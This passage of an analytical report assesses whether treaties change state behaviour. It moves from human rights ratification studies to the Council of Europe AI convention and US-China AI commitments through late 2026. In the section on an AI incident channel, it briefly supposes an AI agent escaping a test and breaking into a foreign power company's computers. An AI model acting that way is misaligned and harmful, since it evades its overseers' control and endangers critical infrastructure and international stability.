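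Hathaway counted ratification with reservations as full ratification, reasoning that a valid reservation should not affect conduct much. This assumption is wrong for the United States and the ICCPR, because the American reservations left little for ratification to change. Counting such cases as full membership makes a treaty look weaker than it may be for states that accept all of it.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result with 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They rated each state every year on a five-point scale covering political killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six UN treaties it had ratified. States that had ratified more of these treaties were more likely to be repressive, even with controls for past repression, income, population, trade and democracy. States whose citizens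 belonged to more international non-governmental organizations had better human rights records.

They called this the "paradox of empty promises". A government ratifies for show and the treaty has no direct effect, but activists then use its standards to press for change. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether ratification made repression worse or whether governments that were already becoming more repressive happened to ratify.

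The estimated harmful effect also depended on how the model accounted for time. In the main model, the estimated effect of each additional treaty was −0.069, where a negative number means more repression. The estimate shrank to −0.043 and was only weakly significant when the model allowed for a general difference between the Cold War and the years after it. It shrank to −0.034 and was no longer significant when the model allowed for differences between individual years, though that model also left out past repression. Much of the apparent harm may therefore have come from something that changed over time in all countries.

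In a 2014 article, Christopher Fariss suggested that stricter human rights monitoring could make it look as if ratifying treaties led to worse conduct. Monitors have better access to prisons and witnesses than they had in the 1970s, and they count abuses that earlier reports ignored, so the same conduct can get a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. Countries were also joining more treaties over this period.

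Fariss built a statistical model that combined the annual ratings with records of specific events such as mass killings, for which standards should have changed less. In the corrected scores, respect for basic rights had improved since about 1980, and the link between ratifying the torture convention and respect for rights turned from negative to positive. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on the data about mass killings, which have become rarer, and may not show that torture has become rarer too. Even if Fariss is right, the positive link could be a selection effect.

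Simmons addressed selection more directly in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, using instruments such as a country's legal tradition and the ratification record of its region. Simmons found ratification led to modest improvements in several areas, but not everywhere. The torture convention helped mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving toward democracy. Citizens there have both a reason to demand change and some hope of getting it, whereas people in stable democracies have less need of the treaty and people under secure dictatorships have little chance of using it.

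The regional instrument is open to doubt. In Latin America in the 1980s, many neighboring countries ended military rule at about the same time, which could explain both why they ratified and why they tortured less. But a regional trend is a weaker explanation for the pattern across types of government, since it would not obviously affect half-democratic countries most.

In *Justice Lost* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that treaties had no effect on most of the worst abusers, even many years after ratification. This is compatible with what Simmons found, because courts and activists rarely have room to act in the most repressive states.

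### Countries that refused an American request

In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), Judith Kelley studied how governments treated a commitment under pressure. As part of its campaign against the International Criminal Court, the United States asked the court's members to sign agreements never to surrender Americans to it, so they had to choose between the treaty and a powerful partner. Kelley compared the governments that signed with those that refused. Governments that had strongly supported the court and had a strong rule of law at home were more likely to refuse.

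Keeping the commitment could cost a government military aid, so compliance in this test should reveal more than easy compliance does. But governments that valued the court had also been keener to join it, so their refusal may reflect their opinion of the court more than any sense of legal duty. Refusing was also easier for most of western Europe, because NATO members were exempt from the aid cuts. Refusals by poorer countries that lost aid are better evidence that some governments will give up money to keep a legal promise.

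### A review of 224 studies

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on treaties in all fields. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. In the Nautilus interview *Do international treaties work?*, one of the review's authors said that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

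The team concluded that treaties have mostly failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to add enforcement mechanisms, because these were the only feature negotiators control that seemed likely to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

The result for trade fits the argument about reciprocity, since a government can answer a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs. The advice on enforcement is less certain because, as the 2007 Hathaway study suggests, states may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already expect to comply. Adding it to another treaty could therefore reduce membership instead of improving members' conduct.

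A pooled average can also hide large differences. If a treaty helps in 30 partly democratic countries and does nothing in 150 others, the average will be close to zero. The review also has the same selection problems as the studies it combines. The most successful arms treaties add little to such research. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, had only two original parties, so statisticians have almost nothing to compare.

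### The advantage of hawkish presidents

Surveys and case histories are more useful than cross-country data for studying how Americans respond to arms agreements. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz used a formal model, a survey experiment and American case histories to study why presidents so often have to promise more military spending to get an arms treaty approved, and why some have to promise more than others. They argued that hawks, who are generally skeptical of arms control, have to promise less than doves, who generally favor it.

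Senators and voters often can't judge a treaty's details, so who recommends it is useful evidence. Suppose half of all possible agreements are good, meaning they would make the country safer. Suppose also that a dovish president would sign every good agreement and 80 percent of the bad ones, while a hawkish president would sign 60 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 possible agreements, the dove would sign 50 good and 40 bad, and the hawk 30 good and 5 bad. An agreement signed by the dove therefore has a 56 percent chance of being good, and one signed by the hawk has an 86 percent chance.

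If senators want to be at least 70 percent sure, they will approve the hawk's agreement as it stands. The dove has to offer something extra, called the premium, such as new weapons that would protect the country if the agreement turned out badly. One example is President Obama's spending plan for the nuclear weapons complex, which helped win votes for New START.

These invented numbers also show a limit to the advantage, since the hawk signs only 35 agreements and the dove signs 90. Electing a hawk makes an agreement easier to ratify once it is signed, but less likely to be signed.

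Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found a similar pattern in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). They asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China over the Arctic and varied the president's reputation and response. Respondents reacted more favorably to a conciliatory policy when it came from a president known as a hawk. In both experiments, respondents judged a brief description of an imaginary president, whereas real senators have staff and classified briefings and must answer to party leaders.

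The Senate easily approved the missile treaty under Ronald Reagan and rejected the test ban under Bill Clinton, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Party is a simpler explanation. Most Democratic senators support arms control whoever is president, so a Republican president can start with their votes and add some from his own party. A Democratic president has to find the missing votes among Republicans, who have less reason to help him. Hawkishness and party overlap so closely among recent presidents that their effects are hard to separate using the historical record. Researchers can separate them in experiments by describing a hawkish Democrat or a dovish Republican.

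### Whether citing a treaty changes public opinion

In a survey experiment published in 2013, Geoffrey Wallace found that Americans were somewhat less likely to support torture when told that international agreements prohibit it. Adam Chilton found in 2014 that Americans were modestly more willing to reform solitary confinement when told that it violated human rights treaties. But Chilton and Mila Versteeg found in 2016 that arguments against torture based on international law or the Constitution made little difference to support for it.

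Legal arguments may have more effect on weapons policy. In a 2016 experiment on American drone strikes, Kreps and Wallace found that respondents became less supportive when they heard that the strikes broke international law. Hearing that the strikes were ineffective had less influence.

The argument can also backfire. In a study published in 2020, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree told some people in Turkey that their country had a treaty obligation to accept Syrian refugees. Those people supported hosting refugees less than people who had not been told about the treaty. A message that works in one country may cause resentment in another, particularly if people think outsiders are imposing the rule.

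In 2016, Michael Horowitz ran an experiment closer to military AI, on weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. Americans were much less opposed to developing these weapons after reading that other countries were doing so, or that the weapons would protect American troops. Public support for a ban may therefore fall if people believe that a rival is cheating or has not joined.

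All of these experiments measure how people respond to a message soon after reading it, usually without having heard the other side. In a real ratification debate, opponents would answer, as home-schooling groups did over the disability convention. Public support also doesn't guarantee Senate votes. Polls in 1999 found that around four in five Americans favored the test ban, but the Senate rejected it. Opinion matters more when a small group cares enough to call its senators, and survey averages don't show how strongly such groups feel.

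### Where the results agree and conflict

Studies disagree most clearly about whether ratifying rights treaties improves or worsens conduct on average. Hathaway found signs of harm, as did Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, while Fariss found a positive link using many of the same human rights reports. The disagreement is mostly about how to measure abuse over time, so adding more countries would not settle it. The evidence of harm now looks weak because the estimated harm shrinks when researchers allow for changes over time. The evidence of a general benefit depends on Fariss's correction to the measure of abuse and doesn't rule out the possibility that states with better conduct are more likely to ratify.

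Researchers agree much more about where treaties can matter. Hathaway's 2007 study, Simmons and Comstock used different methods, but all found that domestic institutions shape a treaty's effect. A treaty has more influence where courts, legislators or activists can use it against the government. None of these studies gives much reason to think that ratification alone restrains a secure dictatorship.

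The studies of rewards and of new governments are harder to reconcile. New governments ratify quickly, as if they expected to gain something, but Nielsen and Simmons found that ratifying brings them almost no rewards from abroad. These governments may be wrong about the rewards, or they may be trying to impress their own citizens. They may also believe in the treaty, which would be the simplest explanation.

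### What averages over 190 states can say about two of them

In a typical study, the United States and China each count as much as Luxembourg. If one of the 166 countries in Hathaway's 2002 data went from the worst torture score to the best, the worldwide average would change by about 0.02 points. A treaty could therefore greatly change how a great power behaves without visibly changing the result, or appear successful overall without affecting that power.

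The United States and China differ from the countries where researchers have found the clearest benefits. Throughout the period these studies cover, the United States has been a democracy with strong courts and China has been under one-party rule. Simmons's results suggest that ratifying a rights treaty would do little in either. The two are also unusual signatories. Most countries that signed the women's convention ratified it within five years, so the United States alone accounts for about 30 of the 406 years of signature without ratification in Comstock's data. Outside pressure should also matter less to both countries, because they give aid rather than depend on it and can retaliate against most critics.

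The usual statistical methods also fit arms agreements poorly, because they assume that one country's ratification does not affect how another behaves. That is reasonable for torture in Norway and Peru but wrong for American and Russian missiles, since each government decides what to build partly by watching the other. The effect of American ratification would depend on whether the rival had ratified and was complying, so there is no single average effect to estimate. How Washington, Moscow and Beijing have responded to one another over nuclear testing is better evidence about an agreement between rivals, even though it comes from very few cases.

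## The Council of Europe's AI convention as a direct test

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention, a human rights treaty, is the first binding international agreement on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention shows how the United States has treated an AI agreement so far, while averages over 150 countries reveal little about how the country would treat one.

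### What the convention requires

Governments promise in the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must protect privacy and equality, require adequate transparency, ensure accountability for harm and assess risks. They must also give people whom an AI system significantly affects a way to challenge its decisions. For example, if a city used AI to decide who qualifies for welfare payments, an applicant should be able to get enough information to contest a refusal and complain to an authority with the power to act.

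The convention provides little outside supervision. Parties choose their own independent oversight bodies. Within two years of joining, each party reports to a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives, whereas the main UN rights treaties have committees of independent experts. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, with no compulsory court procedure of the kind the United States and China have refused in the past.

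The convention also requires little that a state with strong laws doesn't already do. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. Many articles require governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing measures can be enough. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty is shallow for a state with strong laws.

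Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that generally worded obligations need not be weak, and that the treaty's principles could guide the development of human rights law. This is more plausible in Europe than in the United States, because the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and it has no jurisdiction over the United States.

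### Where the text gives way

A government must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 allows it to either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary. If a bank used the city's software to decide who gets a loan, a government might meet its duty by encouraging banks to follow a voluntary code.

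Article 3 excludes national defense entirely. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a powerful model would usually be outside the convention until it released the model.

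Under Article 33, a federal country can reserve the right to carry out the convention only as far as its division of powers allows. The central government must still comply, but where state governments control a provision, it only has to inform them of it and encourage them to act. In the United States, such a reservation would leave much of policing, schooling and welfare administration to the states.

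| Exception | Who asked for it | Closest American condition on an earlier treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice over private companies | United States, with Britain, Canada and Japan | Reservation to the racial discrimination convention against new duties to regulate private conduct |
| National security | European Commission, for the EU's member states | No close equivalent in a rights treaty |
| Research before release | European Commission, with broad support from governments | No close equivalent in a rights treaty |
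| Federal states | Unclear, but it suits the United States | Understanding on state and local governments in the ICCPR |

### Who wanted the exceptions

The drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova notes that the public plenary documents do not show individual states' positions. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) reconstructs the negotiations partly from seven interviews, including one with a government negotiator and one with a representative of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Participants may remember their own side's motives too favorably, but the account agrees with other reports on the main disputes.

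American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the use of AI by the government and contractors acting for it. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so the negotiators did not want to promise more than existing law allowed. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* describes comments from September 2022 in which Britain, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector.

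The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the Commission proposed time limits on the opt-out, but the American approach prevailed. Hoxtell also describes the result as an opt-in model. The final text is a little stronger than an opt-in, because a government that doesn't apply the rules to companies must still address the risks those companies create and declare how it will do so.

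The EU wanted the weaker rule on national security, which was to leave it out of the convention. Its member states had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act, the EU law on AI then under negotiation, and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits in that area. The EU prevailed. The Commission also sought an exemption for law enforcement, but the convention still covers ordinary police work.

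It is less clear who asked for the federal clause. Canada and Switzerland are federations, like the United States, but the explanatory report cites a similar clause in the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. The United States used that clause when it ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006.

Companies had little reason to fight the text. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the talks, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. Hoxtell explains that American companies did not expect the treaty to bring them new rules, while companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

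### Exceptions in the text and reservations afterward

The American reservations to the ICCPR reduced only the United States' own commitments, whereas the exceptions in the AI convention are available to every party that meets their terms, including governments that never wanted them. Eleven European governments objected that the American reservation on executing juvenile offenders was incompatible with the ICCPR's purpose. No government can object on that ground when another uses an exception in the AI convention.

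A declaration about companies is also easier to change than a reservation. States generally can't add a reservation after ratifying, but a party that promised to apply the full rules to companies could later switch to voluntary measures by sending a letter. The other parties could discuss the effects at the Conference of the Parties but could not block the change.

The flexible text probably made it easier to restrict reservations. A footnote in a December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, suggested that reservations "should in principle not be necessary". The final text allows only one reservation, for federal states. The US Senate therefore could not use a reservation to protect free speech, although it did so for the ICCPR. According to the explanatory report, the article on democratic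 processes does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, which partly addresses this concern. The Senate could still declare the convention non-self-executing.

The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* links these compromises to a common trade-off in rights treaties, in which stricter terms attract fewer ratifications. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred wide membership to an ambitious text. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover companies and public bodies equally, and a committee report urged the Assembly to call on member states to apply the full rules to companies. So far only Norway and the EU have declared that they will, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

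### Signatures and ratifications

The Council of Europe, whose secretary general is the convention's depositary, announced that the European Union had ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)). It also announced that Albania's signature on June 15 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe (2026)). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed the EU's ratification as the only one.

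Five signatories must ratify the convention before it takes effect, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe member states. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Of the other 20 signatories, 15 are members of the Council of Europe, and none of those 15 belongs to the EU. After the EU's ratification, four more are therefore needed, and at least three of them will probably come from those 15.

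The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not bind anyone until April 1, 2027.

Some websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) dated its entry into force to November 1, 2025 and named Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The treaty database lists Britain and Norway only as signatories and does not list France separately.

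Ratification has been slow, even compared with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications to enter into force. Four countries had ratified the cybercrime convention 27 months after it opened for signature. At the same point, the AI convention has one ratification, although that ratification covers 27 countries.

### The American signature under Trump

The Biden administration presented its signature as a continuation of existing policy. The US State Department (2024) said the convention's principles had "long been supported by the United States". Hoxtell reports that American officials also saw a treaty among democracies as a tool in the rivalry with China. Signing alone brought much of that benefit, which fits the theory that states sign for easy approval.

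Biden left office four and a half months later without sending the treaty to the Senate. Opposition at home could also explain his decision, since Democrats and their allies held only 51 Senate seats. There is no sign that President Trump, who revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, has sent the treaty either. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to govern AI centrally. Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely.

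The Dutch Treaty Database still listed the United States' signature in October 2026. It showed no American declaration about private companies, but the United States could wait until ratification to make one. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, but he did not withdraw the signature on the AI convention. Like the test ban treaty, which George W. Bush opposed but did not unsign, the convention is not about to take effect and does not threaten Americans with prosecution.

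The United States has continued some of the practices the convention requires without ratifying it. In April 2025 Trump's budget office told federal agencies to test AI systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, assess their impact, and offer people a way to appeal. The president can change those instructions on his own, and ratification would have made it harder to do so without breaking a promise to other countries.

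A future president might try to join the AI convention without a Senate vote. In 2013 President Obama joined a treaty on mercury pollution by executive agreement, arguing that existing American law was enough to carry it out. The same argument could work for much of the AI convention, but senators would probably object that human rights treaties customarily need their consent.

The AI convention fits the American pattern in most respects. The United States helped weaken the text, signed it as a statement of existing policy, and took no visible step toward ratifying it. But 27 months without ratification is too short to prove much, because the fastest American ratification of a core UN rights treaty took six and a half years, and 19 other signatories of the AI convention have not ratified it either.

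Negotiators weakened the treaty partly to keep the United States involved, but it may never join. The treaty might not have been much stronger without the United States, though, because Britain, Canada and Japan wanted the same flexibility for companies, and the EU itself insisted on the exclusion for national security.

### China's absence

China took no part in the negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe did, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Only those states, the Council's members and the EU can sign before the treaty takes effect. After that, the Council of Europe could invite China to join if the parties consented unanimously. China's absence therefore differs from its delay in ratifying the ICCPR, which it signed, and is little evidence of which AI rules it would accept. Russia could not take part as a member because the Council of Europe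 had expelled it in March 2022, a month before the negotiating committee first met.

Without China, the convention also can't test whether each of the two leading AI states would restrain itself if the other did. The United States would need some other benefit as a reason to ratify.

### A treaty that followed the law

The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the AI Act and related EU laws as setting a higher standard than the treaty. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention's rules to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) had drafted such a declaration in its proposal to ratify.

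The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year before the treaty committee first met, and the EU adopted the law before it signed the treaty. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew compliance with the act would satisfy the convention, and that this guided their whole approach to the talks. The causal link therefore runs mostly from the law to the ratification, which makes this an unusually clear example of the selection effect.

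Ratification could still constrain the EU if it later wanted to weaken the AI Act, because it would have to meet its treaty obligations in some other way. The constraint is probably weak, since the obligations are general and the EU can amend its declaration about companies at any time.

The next ratifications may also come from states that already have similar rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have signed, and they apply many EU market laws through the European Economic Area. If they ratified after adopting the AI Act, the treaty would have the three Council of Europe members it needs, but their ratifications would not show that the treaty had changed anyone's policy.

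Switzerland would be a better test, because it is outside both the EU and the European Economic Area. In February 2025 its government said it would ratify the convention and draft the necessary changes to Swiss law, on matters such as transparency and discrimination. If the Swiss parliament passes new protections for that purpose, the treaty is more likely to be their cause. But the government was already considering how to regulate AI, so it might have proposed some of the same protections without a treaty.

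## AI declarations and the understandings between Washington and Beijing

Most of what the United States and China have promised about AI consists of political commitments, which, unlike the AI convention, need no ratification. A leader or minister can endorse them without a vote at home. A government that refuses to join one can't blame its legislature, so its refusal is better evidence of what its leaders want than a failure to ratify a treaty is.

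### What each government endorsed

The table lists 14 documents and UN votes by date. None of the 14 creates a legal duty to limit AI. REAIM is a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain" that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Document | United States | China | Main commitment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, Feb 2023 | Joined | Joined | Use military AI responsibly | Summits in 2024 and 2026 |
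| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Joined | Joined | Study the risks of the most capable models together | International scientific reports |
| US-led declaration on military AI, Nov 2023 | Joined | Stayed out | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to shut systems down | Meeting of endorsing states in March 2024 |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, Dec 2023 | For | Abstained | Request a report from the secretary-general | Report in 2024, informal talks in 2025 |
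| UN resolution on safe AI, Mar 2024 (American draft) | Supported | Supported | Promote safe and trustworthy civilian AI | No deadlines |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Work toward shared thresholds for severe risks | The next summit adopted none |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, Jul 2024 (Chinese draft) | Supported | Supported | Help poorer countries use AI | Chinese training workshops |
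| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, Sep 2024 | Joined | Stayed out | Keep humans appropriately involved | UN resolution on military AI that December |
| Paris summit statement, Feb 2025 | Refused | Joined | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | Summit in New Delhi |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | Against | Abstained | Finish drafting elements of a possible agreement | Experts due to report in November 2026 |
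| REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña, Feb 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | Human responsibility, risk assessments and testing | Voluntary exchange of information |
| UN vote on an AI scientific panel, Feb 2026 | Against | For | Appoint 40 experts to assess AI | First meeting in July 2026 |
| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | Joined | Joined | Widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily on security | Summit in Switzerland in 2027 |
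| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | Outside testing and alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines |

The United States joined or supported all eight items from before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, but only one of the six since. China joined or supported four of the first eight and three of the last six. The American record changed partly because Biden's officials wrote or helped shape several of the earlier texts.

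Bletchley produced the most follow-up. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and several governments set up institutes to test models. China signed the declaration but did not join a narrower arrangement for testing models before release. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect* that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, and the Paris summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought the Paris summit was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

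At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Most of the large American developers did so, but several other signatories missed the deadline. The governments also planned to set shared risk thresholds, but did not agree on any in Paris.

At the New Delhi summit, Trump's science adviser repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American delegation then endorsed the summit's declaration. These positions are compatible because the declaration was voluntary and did not bind any government. Washington and Beijing can both easily be persuaded to join a text of that kind.

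The Trump administration has been less accommodating at the UN. In 2023, the United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed 152 to 4 with Russia and India opposed. In 2025, it joined Russia in voting against a resolution on the same subject, which passed 164 to 6. It also voted against appointing the scientific panel, joined only by Paraguay.

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on November 9, 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each company decide when testing is appropriate, and they set no common limit on risk. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents.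 That promise is more specific and would be easier to check, because a signer would have broken it if an incident became public and the signer had shared no alert.

### Whether the most capable states promise least

In a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman observes that governments' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments on military AI "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". The A Coruña summit fits this pattern well. Thirty-five of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its document, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries don't. Russia, another major military power, voted against both resolutions on autonomous weapons.

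The pattern is weaker among countries below the top rank. Britain, France and South Korea have advanced armed forces and endorsed the A Coruña document. Ukraine also endorsed it, and probably has more experience using AI-guided drones in combat than any other signatory. But Ukraine depends on European governments that support such texts, so its endorsement may reflect diplomacy more than a willingness to limit its drones.

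Capability also can't explain why the United States changed its position. It was at least as capable as any rival in 2023, when it wrote a declaration on military AI and recruited more than 50 other countries to join. The declaration required little of the Pentagon, which already had a directive on testing, legal review and human judgment in autonomous weapons, so it was shallow for the United States in Downs and colleagues' terms. But the REAIM document of 2026 was not much more demanding, and by then the United States had a different president, who opposed such texts on principle.

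China's record suggests that capable states are willing to endorse a commitment as long as it permits what they plan to do. In 2018 its diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. They later defined unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other features, nobody could stop once started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave China's own programs almost untouched. Testing this explanation is harder than counting endorsements, because it requires knowing a government's plans.

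Companies' decisions on the Paris Call don't fit the simple version either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and Google didn't, though all three build some of the world's most capable models.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed to more with each other than in some larger forums. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published no joint document, but each included the point in its own written summary of the meeting, in nearly the same words.

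The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The February 2023 draft of the American declaration on military AI contained a similar commitment, but the final version left it out. China had declined to join the declaration, so Xi's agreement in Lima was the newer commitment.

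The Lima statement is also narrower than the American policy. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI systems that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president who had eight minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still be making the decision, which is all the statement requires. Neither government can see inside the other's command system, so neither can check compliance. Both have strong reasons of their own to keep humans in charge of a nuclear launch, so they may well follow the statement, but it would be hard to tell whether it had changed their behavior.

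### A channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington that September. After the first meeting, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve. The second meeting produced two written promises on AI: a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

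The governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The texts differ in only two details. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, even though the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's term.

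Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman describing a session during that month's trade talks as the first AI dialogue. It was the first within the trade consultations, but officials from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing any agreement.

The Chinese release also mentioned a memorandum on military crisis communication, which the two armed forces agreed to sign "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders would jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the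 one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

An incident channel could be useful even if neither side limits its AI. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick, credible explanation could keep them from retaliating. Both governments would benefit from avoiding an unwanted conflict, so they would have a reason to use the channel without outside enforcement.

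Neither text defines an incident or names the offices that would answer. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two governments used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain their ships' movements. A channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. The American and Chinese defense ministries set up a direct telephone line in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take the American defense secretary's call.

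### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the promise from the interview:

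- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would be a large commitment. Read literally, it would forbid air defense systems on American ships from firing at incoming missiles without an operator approving each shot, which they can already do. The third version would allow a commander to approve an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, so almost any army could accept it without changing its plans.

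China's account contains none of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but presents this as Xi's proposal and doesn't mention military decisions, the dialogue, or the incident channel agreed in September. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

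| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Nov 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Separate written summaries |
| Washington, Sep 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The same, plus a plan to sign a military memorandum | Separate written statements |
| Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, in three versions | AI should remain under human control | An official's interview, and a Chinese summary of Xi's remarks |

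A spoken promise can bind a state in law. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to it. But a court would need evidence of what Trump and Xi said and that they intended to be bound. In his interview, Bessent gave three versions of what they said and no sign that they intended to be bound, so the understanding is at most a political commitment.

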